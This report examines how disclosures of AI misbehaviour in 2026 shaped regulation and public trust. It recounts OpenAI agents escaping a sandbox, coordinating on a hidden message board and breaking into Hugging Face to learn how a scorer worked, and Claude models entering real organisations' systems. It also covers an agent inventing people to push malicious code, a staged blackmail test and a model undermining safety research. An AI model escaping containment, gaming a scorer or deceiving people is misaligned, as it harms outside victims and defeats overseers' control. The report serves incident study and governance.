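# How publicised AI misbehaviour affects regulation and public trust in AI labs

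## What counts as publicised AI misbehaviour

AI misbehaviour is conduct by an artificial intelligence system that the people running it neither asked for nor permitted, such as cheating on a task, lying about the result or breaking into a computer. The public learns of it through an *incident disclosure*, a statement by a lab, a tester or a victim that an AI system misbehaved or that someone misused it. AI labs are the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the summer of 2026, several disclosures came out within weeks of one another, after models being tested had reached the systems of real companies, and they drew attention from newspapers and legislators. Hardly any readers of these disclosures can examine a model themselves, so most of what they know about its behaviour comes from the company that built it or from testers to whom that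 company gave access.

### Testing for dangerous behaviour

Developers train a model on large amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do, because they do not program its abilities directly. Anthropic assesses its models before release for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and bases its protections on the results (Anthropic, 2026). It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to help a person with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, so it releases the model with automated filters against such requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also examines advanced models from several labs to find risks before they reach the public.

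Much of this testing concerns *agents*. An agent gets a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works through many steps without a person approving each one. Testers have to let it run code without knowing beforehand what the code will do, so they use a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from real systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the process. The model chooses an action, a control program outside the sandbox sends the command in, and the code runs there, where any damage should stay. AISI distinguishes limits on the model's tools, barriers around the host machine and control of the network, and a sandbox can be strong on one of these but offer no protection on another.

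Even a carefully built sandbox has security flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited security at dozens of technology companies, calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet.

A chatbot combines a model with standing instructions, monitoring and *classifiers*, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The same model can be released with different sets of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

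In a *safeguards-off evaluation*, testers run the model without the filters and monitoring used in the public product, to measure what it can do. If the filters stayed on, a failed attack might show only that a filter had worked. OpenAI (2026) said it switched off its classifiers in a hacking test to estimate the model's maximum ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) justifies leaving internet access on by noting that a capable human attacker would have it too.

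Results from this method transfer poorly to the product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one hacking evaluation, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold once OpenAI added ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model. This is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about the lab itself, where capable models do run with fewer protections. AISI warns of harm from agents that labs and testers run in research settings before any customer sees them.

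Labs publish many of their test results in a *system card*, which accompanies a model and reports its capabilities, tests and known failures. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces the form to the "model cards" that researchers proposed in 2018, and to Meta's later argument that documenting the model alone is not enough because risk arises in the whole system around it. No common template exists. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from five leading developers and found major differences in scope and depth; across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared in more than 90 per cent, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

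A card can also disclose something without anyone noticing. The Norwegian research centre Simula reviewed the card for two earlier Anthropic models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights a finding by AISI that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic had published this result under a reassuring headline. Simula found similar limitations in the cards from OpenAI and Google, and noted that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results.

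### Four kinds of event

News reports often run together events that have little in common beyond an AI system and something going wrong.

A *staged test finding* is misbehaviour in a fictional scenario built to provoke it, with no effect outside the test. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a test that placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it. The model threatened to expose an engineer's affair.

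A *test breach* happens when a model under test reaches or harms real systems outside the test. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Misbehaviour in ordinary use* happens while a model does real work, for customers or for the lab's own staff. OpenAI paused a pre-release model it was using internally after the model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

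In *misuse by outsiders*, the system does what its user wants, and the user is the wrongdoer. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) lists, for example, the use of face-swapping software to get past a financial firm's identity check.

These types of event support different conclusions. A staged finding shows that a model can behave in a certain way under pressure that someone designed, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. A breach is evidence about both the model and the tester's containment, and separating the two takes an investigation. Fraud with a face-swapping tool may involve no misbehaviour by the software. The obvious remedies for such fraud are policing and limits on access, which would do nothing about an agent that breaks into a server on its own.

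Headlines seldom mention that an incident happened during a test. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), for the broadcaster DW, leaves the test out of its title, though the article quotes OpenAI's chief executive saying that the incident happened during an evaluation. Specialists also group different incidents together, sometimes with good reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at the same level of a scale for loss of control, because nobody had authorised what the agents did. That is a fair basis for a scale, but it hides the fact that OpenAI's models forced their way onto the internet, whereas AISI had opened the connection itself and insists that its own case was no sandbox escape. Both count as test breaches, because a test breach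 is any case in which a model being tested reaches real systems, whatever barriers were in place.

Some cases do not fit neatly into any category. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, but 18 of the 44 cases come from METR's own capability tests, in which models cheated. The cheating was not staged, and cheating within a test is not a breach of it. These cases are probably better evidence of how models behave in ordinary work than staged scenarios are, because the models were simply trying to finish a task.

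A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it can belong to any of the four kinds. During AISI's tests in July 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the tests, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because of human vigilance.

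Whether AI misbehaviour counts as an "incident" depends on whose definition applies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "harm or near harm". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, as does the European Union's AI Act. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a *hazard*, according to a summary by techUK, a British trade association. The OECD's public monitor sorts events by their news coverage, so what journalists choose to write about can change how an event is recorded. Under the rules in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event filed as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles fall under "hazard".

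Older dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, because these reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. For now, the public hears about an AI near miss mainly when someone involved decides to publish it.

### From an event to a rule

Several steps separate a model's misbehaviour from a new law. Someone detects the misbehaviour. A lab, tester or victim decides to disclose it and writes a description, which outside reviewers may check. The press covers the story, the public forms an opinion, and governments respond or do nothing. That response changes what the next lab expects to gain or lose by disclosing.

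Some cases of AI misbehaviour never become public, first because they go undetected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Companies' decisions about what to disclose probably keep more cases from the public than failures of detection do. McGregor points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would want a company's honest written account of a harm, so the firms best placed to explain failures have reason not to record them.

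METR's catalogue shows how much differences in disclosure can distort a count. Of its 24 cases, all taken from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR included every individual case it found described in enough detail, so a company that writes up more cases gets a longer list, and the totals don't establish that Anthropic's models behave seven times as badly. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept back. Aviation has had the same limitation for decades. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation warns against using its reports to estimate how frequent incidents are, or whether they are increasing. A rise in AI disclosures could mean worse behaviour, better detection or more candour.

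The steps do not always come in order. A victim may publish before the lab does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. People may also react before the facts are known. Three days after OpenAI first described its breach, Booth reported that the public still did not know how long the agents had run or what instructions they had received, and several experts said this made the severity hard to judge. The same article quoted a New York legislator calling for mandatory disclosure, a month before OpenAI published its full technical report.

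The Social Amplification of Risk Framework, a theory from social science, covers the middle of this sequence. It holds that news about a danger shapes the public response, which can be much larger or smaller than the damage would suggest. Bryce (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, compares the framework with 20 years of American news about risks. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, apply it to AI. They surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China and related their sense of risk from "hallucinations" (false statements by a model) to their views of media narratives and of government performance. This kind of survey shows which opinions go together but does not establish that media coverage caused them.

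The argument that governments should draw on disclosed incidents predates the 2026 breaches. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies publish information about their systems, independent parties check it, and regulators use a reporting system for harmful events to find where existing rules fall short.

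A change that follows an incident may have other causes. A bill introduced a month afterwards may have been in draft for a year. Occasionally, whoever made the change says that an incident prompted it. Anthropic, for example, says that in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk that its models act in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. No comparable statement exists for most of the effects that people attribute to disclosures.

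### Three meanings of trust

"Trust in AI labs" can mean believing that a company is honest, believing that it is competent, or being comfortable with the technology it sells. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) gives standard definitions of the first two. Integrity-based trust is the perception that the other party keeps to principles one finds acceptable, and competence-based trust is the perception that it has the skills the job requires. Someone may have both kinds of trust in a lab and still be uncomfortable giving its agent access to their email.

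Surveys combine different kinds of trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) scores trust in the technology (chatbots, language models, robots, game-playing AI) separately from trust in the industry, but its industry score averages answers to three different questions. One asks about general trust in AI companies, from 1 to 7. The other two ask whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, with "no" scored as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. A person might start at 4 on all three, read a frank account of a breach, and conclude that the company does put safety first (7) but cannot control its models (1). Their average would still be 4, even though two of their answers had changed.

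A candid disclosure can have this effect because it reveals both a failure and the company's willingness to publish something against its own interest, which suggests honesty. When OpenAI admitted that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a reader could respect the admission and also conclude that the company had missed a warning.

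Experiments in other fields support parts of this. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* (Meng, Ji and Sun, 2026) reports three online experiments on food brands. In the first two, a brand that volunteered a drawback of one product, such as high sugar, earned more trust for another of its products than a brand that praised itself. The effect weakened when the drawback was unexpected, so it may be weaker for AI labs, since a model attacking another company is much more surprising than sugar in a drink. Vaccines are closer to AI in their stakes. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes pre-registered experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, in which openness about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines reduced people's willingness to take them but increased trust in the health authorities. Readers have more reason to suspect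 a lab's motives, though, because it is selling its model, while the health authorities were not selling the vaccines.

A lab that discloses a failure may also gain little in perceived honesty. Kim and colleagues review research suggesting that people discount a single honest act, because dishonest people behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching. They tend to excuse a single poor performance too, because capable people sometimes perform badly. But they treat a single dishonest act as reliable evidence of low integrity. If people judge companies as they judge one another, a lab has little to gain or lose by frankly reporting one failure, and much to lose by hiding one.

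## The test breaches disclosed in 2026

Most of what the public knows about AI test breaches in 2026 came out because of one of them, the July break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models had entered other organisations' systems as early as April, and OpenAI's models had got into Australian government websites in June, but both labs found these cases only when the Hugging Face breach led them to review their records.

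### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, agents taking OpenAI's hacking tests reached the public internet through Artifactory, a program OpenAI had installed to supply them with software packages. Between July 11 and July 13, they took control of parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. These dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in late August, and nobody outside the two companies knew them at the time.

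Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and on July 16 published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had recovered more than 17,000 recorded events and had gone to the police, but it did not know whose model the agents were using. It considered both a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated and a freely downloadable model that had none. The attack in fact came from a lab's own models, which the lab was testing.

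On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the intruder had touched any OpenAI data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym but still didn't suspect a connection to the Hugging Face break-in. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned that it was the source of the break-in because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in the aftermath. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) pieced this together from a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

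In that first post OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network and came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face's records were needed to connect the two events. OpenAI might well have disclosed the breach even if Hugging Face had not, since its staff had found the stolen credentials by then. But Hugging Face had already publicly reported an attack by an unknown AI, so OpenAI was identifying the AI behind a known attack rather than deciding whether to make the attack public.

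### What OpenAI's later accounts added

OpenAI called the findings in its July 21 post preliminary. It said that models stuck on a difficult test found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and stole the answers. The post included no dates for these events and nothing about earlier trouble with the same agents or software.

A week later OpenAI said that the "pre-release model" in its first post was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to sell and had since shut down and encrypted. It also said that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. On July 29 OpenAI added that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings, and that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, would publish their own review.

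Hugging Face published far more than OpenAI in the same week. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's update with Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction. The reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face also had to revise its account, later correcting the length of the campaign, its description of the datasets and, on July 30, which third parties had been involved (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Some of the change in OpenAI's account is therefore what any investigation of this size would produce.

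On August 5 OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference, and their account put the start of the events two months earlier than previously disclosed. According to a timeline Willison drew up from the recording, agents that could not finish their tasks during training in May started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and these grew into an improvised message board. On May 26 the agents used Artifactory to get indirect access to the internet. By July 4 agents were so active that Artifactory crashed.

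OpenAI published the full technical report on August 26, 36 days after its first post. The public learned from it how much OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand. The team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May had also seen the message board. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

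Eight days after that alert, responders recovering from the crash found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took the server offline on July 5, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and reported a vulnerability to Artifactory's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon.

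The July 21 post was right that the agents had used a previously unknown flaw to get out. But it left readers to think that the escape had come without earlier signs, when agents had already got online through the same program in May and had taken it over in June. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. Other people in the company did, but the warning did not reach those leaders. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

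OpenAI may not have been able to give a full account in its first post on July 21, because reconstructing weeks of agent activity takes time and the company had made the connection with Hugging Face only the day before. Leaving out the July 5 incident is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had already opened a formal investigation into it and written to the software's maker. Perhaps nobody had yet seen that it was part of the same series of events, but even one sentence about it would have changed how the post read.

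The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July OpenAI had written that the models went to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Staff from METR and Redwood came to a different view after spending six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They told Forlini (2026), for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce the answer to any task without solving it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honest. Of the 1,200 agents the reviewers found on the message board, about 700 joined the attack.

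OpenAI largely agrees in its blog post of August 26. It adds that its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the effort gained no points. The technical report of the same date still describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Forlini pointed out that the report also leaves out the exact prompt the agents received.

OpenAI did volunteer one finding that counts against it. It ran its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning on the records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not these tests.

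### Anthropic's search of old tests

Two days after OpenAI's first post, Anthropic started looking for similar events in its own hacking tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. On the first day, July 23, they found enough to halt all hacking tests. By the next day, they had identified six runs in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

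All three incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside company that builds test environments. A misunderstanding between the two firms left an internet connection open. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

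Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but it has security staff and AI-assisted monitoring, and most organisations have much less. Without the search, these incidents would probably have stayed unknown, even to the victims.

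Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The figure is useful because few disclosures include a denominator. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after its own breach, but its August report has no count of those that reached outside systems. But Anthropic's figure covers only its hacking tests, and Claude later also caused trouble in tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic had reason to investigate as early as April, when its model Claude Mythos Preview sent a researcher an unexpected email. But it dates its large review to July, after OpenAI's models had broken into a company and the company had disclosed the breach. In its post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other labs to search their own records. It also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, starting with the fact that it had found them itself.

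### Australia and Philadelphia

OpenAI was also searching its past training and testing, and in mid-August it found that its models had got into Australian government websites in June. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists four affected public bodies. The most serious case involved a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A model researching spending on skin medicines in Victoria ran commands on the service, took internal files and credentials, and wrote files to it. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. The material that agents downloaded from another of the four bodies appears to have been public anyway.

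This disclosure went much worse for OpenAI than the one in July. The company told the Australian authorities in September by writing to a general email address. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare breach himself on September 24, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. OpenAI then published its own account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on September 28, apologizing for both the access and how it had responded.

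On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it had so far found no other activity as severe or as large as the break-in at Hugging Face. That may still be true despite the Australian case, since the Medicare service held aggregate statistics, while Hugging Face lost control of whole clusters of servers. But OpenAI knew about the Australian case by August 26 and did not mention it in its August report. The report covered only the Hugging Face incident, so the omission did not make it false, but it was not a full account of what OpenAI's models had done that summer.

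Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed another incident, at the New South Wales national parks service. Kwon promised that the company would notify any more victims "promptly and directly". At the same hearing Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. He could not say what Anthropic's customers might have done with its models.

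One day later, Anthropic contacted the police in Philadelphia about a tip that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted on July 18. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a police form about an unsolved murder and claimed that it might have information. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published its report on October 9. The police found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective, but they still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's report also covered a second case, in which a model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed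 the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies.

The Philadelphia case is only loosely a test breach, because the model was supposed to be working on live websites and no barrier failed. Its link to Hugging Face is also weaker than those of the July and August discoveries, for which the labs themselves named the cause. The case probably came to light because Anthropic was by then searching far more of its records than it had in July.

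AISI's breach also happened in July, when an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. AISI, a government tester, published its report in October, about three months later. OpenAI took less time to publish its technical report on Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's autumn pause

In August, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for customers. The largest run it had planned was still on hold when it described the pause in a post on August 26.

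On September 20, during a training task that was supposed to be offline, an agent got round OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to another company's public chatbot. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it ought to have stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

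OpenAI at first stopped only that run. It then decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and done further test attacks on its own defences. It admitted in the announcement that its *safety case*, the written argument that the work was safe, had relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, a Russian news item, dates the restart to October 1.

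The harm was trivial compared with July's, but the response was much broader. In June, staff had seen agents scanning the network and let the run continue. In September, OpenAI halted work on its best models for over a week because of a few questions to a chatbot. The Hugging Face breach and the publicity around it probably contributed to that difference, although OpenAI was also dealing with more capable models by then.

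A further post followed in October. OpenAI had used AI agents to attack the few services that still connected its training systems to the internet, and the agents had found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without internet access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that other companies will decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities that agents find in their products, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports.

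### How long disclosure took

The intervals in the table at the end of this section start from the first known harm to outside systems. "Detection" means the day the lab recognised the activity or, for Hugging Face, the day of the alert that led to that recognition. Where a company gave only a month, or wrote "mid-August", the table shows a range or an approximate figure.

The starting point changes the disclosure delay most in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI published two days after the July 19 alert. That was 24 days after June 27, when its responders had already seen the agents using the message board, and about eight weeks after a team noticed the internet access in late May. The agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face on either of those earlier dates, so OpenAI had no victim to warn, but it could have reported the containment failure.

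In most of these cases, the lab took longer to discover the breach than to decide what to do about it. Faster detection could have helped the victims of Anthropic's breaches months sooner, whereas faster publication would have helped them a few days sooner at most. The Australian case is the exception, because OpenAI knew about that breach for weeks before it told anyone.

The Hugging Face and Australian cases fit a pattern in which labs publish quickly when a victim has already gone public. In the Australian case, the victims did not know about the breach, and OpenAI was slow to disclose it. Anthropic's July disclosure is an exception, because Anthropic published within a week even though its victims had noticed nothing. However, OpenAI had just shown that a lab could admit to a breach, and anyone might have asked Anthropic whether it had checked for its own.

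Several of the events announced between July and October happened before the break-in at Hugging Face or within days of it. They became news later because the labs had started looking for them.

| Breach | Days from event to detection | Days from detection to notifying victims | Days from detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face (July 11) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude in three organisations' systems (earliest in April) | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3 (one victim still not reached by July 30) | 6 |
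| OpenAI models on Australian government websites (June) | about 45 to 75 | about 17 to 40 | about 40 (by the prime minister); about 44 (by OpenAI) |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police (July 18) | 72 | 9 | 11 |
| OpenAI agent contacting an outside chatbot (September 20) | detected during the run | no date published | 10 or fewer |

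## What a lab gains and loses by disclosing

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within days but took weeks to disclose the Australian breaches. Economists have studied choices like these since around 1980, mostly in companies that know something unflattering about a product or their finances and could withhold it. Their theory starts from the surprising result that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet.

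### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the result with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller cannot lie on the label but may leave it blank. A buyer who sees a blank label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, a buyer who sees "at least six" can conclude that the box holds exactly six. The seller can do no better than print the true number, even if it is low and no one else sells apples.

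Economists call this *unravelling*. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will guess that the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades too. That lowers the employer's guess about the remaining students to 2.45, so more of them reveal their grades, and this continues until the employer can infer that anyone still silent has an average of about 2.0.

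Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something. Grossman also requires that the seller knows the truth and that anyone can check the seller's claims afterwards for free.

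AI incidents meet these conditions poorly. A lab that has had no breach cannot credibly report zero, because outsiders have no way to count breaches themselves. It can publish the number of records it searched, as Anthropic did, but readers still have to trust the search. Labs with clean records therefore tend to stay silent, as do labs with something to hide, so outsiders cannot safely assume the worst about every silent lab.

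### Why companies keep quiet anyway

Verrecchia's 1983 version of the theory adds a cost of disclosing. In Smith's account, a firm reveals its value only if that value, minus the cost, exceeds what investors would pay for a silent firm. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10. Firms worth less than 20 stay silent, so investors value a silent firm at 10, the average for that group. A firm worth exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it discloses. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no firm discloses. An AI lab that discloses has to pay for lawyers and staff time, and may reveal technical details that could help a rival or an attacker.

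Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers would withhold news whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One answer, in the form Smith teaches, is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has any news. A manager with bad news can then pass for one who knows nothing, and the more plausible that ignorance is, the more bad news the manager can hide. With the same range of values, if half of all managers know nothing, the others hide any value below about 41. If only a tenth know nothing, the cut-off falls to about 24.

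An AI lab that has never searched its old test records can truthfully say that it knows of no breach, which gives it a reason not to search. Anthropic was in this position with its three break-ins before July 23, 2026. It had not disclosed them because it did not know about them, but nobody outside the company could have told its silence apart from concealment.

Some audiences also draw no conclusion from a lab's silence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists naive audiences among the known obstacles to unravelling. Most newspaper readers do not know which labs run hacking tests, so they would hardly notice which labs had published nothing about such tests.

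These theories are better at explaining why firms hide bad news than why they disclose it. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more than the standard theories can account for. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if the news comes out late. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds the theoretical reason that uncertainty about the costs of disclosure, and not just their level, can lead firms to publish bad news systematically.

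### A worked example

Suppose outsiders value a lab at 100 if it has had no incident, 60 if it discloses one and 30 if they catch it hiding one. These numbers could stand for share price, sales or goodwill. Suppose they also put the chance of an incident at 20 per cent. They would then value a silent lab at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

Disclosing an incident is worth a guaranteed 60 to a lab. Staying silent is worth 92 if the incident remains secret and 30 if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is *e*, silence is worth 92 − 62*e* on average, so disclosure is better on average when *e* is greater than 32/62, or about 52 per cent.

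Now suppose people respect candour enough to value the disclosing lab at 70. They still value a silent lab at 92, because it does not earn the extra 10 for candour. The threshold falls to 22/62, or about 35 per cent.

Both results hold the outsiders' estimate fixed at 20 per cent. In practice, the estimate changes with the news and with what people believe about labs in general. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates.

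| Outsiders' estimate that a silent lab has had an incident | Value of a silent lab | Chance of exposure above which disclosure pays, if a disclosing lab is worth 60 | The same, if a disclosing lab is worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 57% | 43% |
| 20% | 92 | 52% | 35% |
| 50% | 80 | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | 60 | any chance at all | always pays |

The bottom row represents Grossman's sceptical buyers. The top row is less reassuring, because if the public came to believe that every lab discloses its AI's misbehaviour, a lab with misbehaviour to disclose would gain more by hiding it.

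*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarises their study of attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015. Firms that immediately disclosed an attack lost on average 0.72 per cent of their share value over the following month, while firms that stayed silent until outsiders discovered the attack lost 3.56 per cent. Taken at face value, these averages would make disclosure worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed about 20 per cent (0.72 divided by 3.56).

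The true threshold is probably higher, because the hidden attacks were more severe and would have cost more than 0.72 per cent even if the firms had disclosed them. From the difference in losses, the researchers estimate that managers disclose when there is a 40 per cent chance that investors already believe an attack has happened. That figure measures suspicion rather than the chance of exposure, so it does not confirm the 52 per cent in the example, but it supports the idea that companies disclose when they think people are close to finding out.

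### OpenAI and Anthropic against the theory

OpenAI had little to gain from silence by the time it knew what had happened. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI had told Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. With exposure almost certain, a silent lab in the example would be worth little more than 30. Disclosing is the better choice at those odds, even if nobody gives the lab credit for honesty. OpenAI's decision to publish on July 21 is therefore weak evidence of how it treats secrets it could keep.

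The cases without a public victim are better evidence. When agents took control of OpenAI's package server in early July, no outsider knew, and OpenAI did not announce it. OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian authorities about a breach that the authorities had not noticed. Both cases fit the theory, although poor communication inside the company would also explain them.

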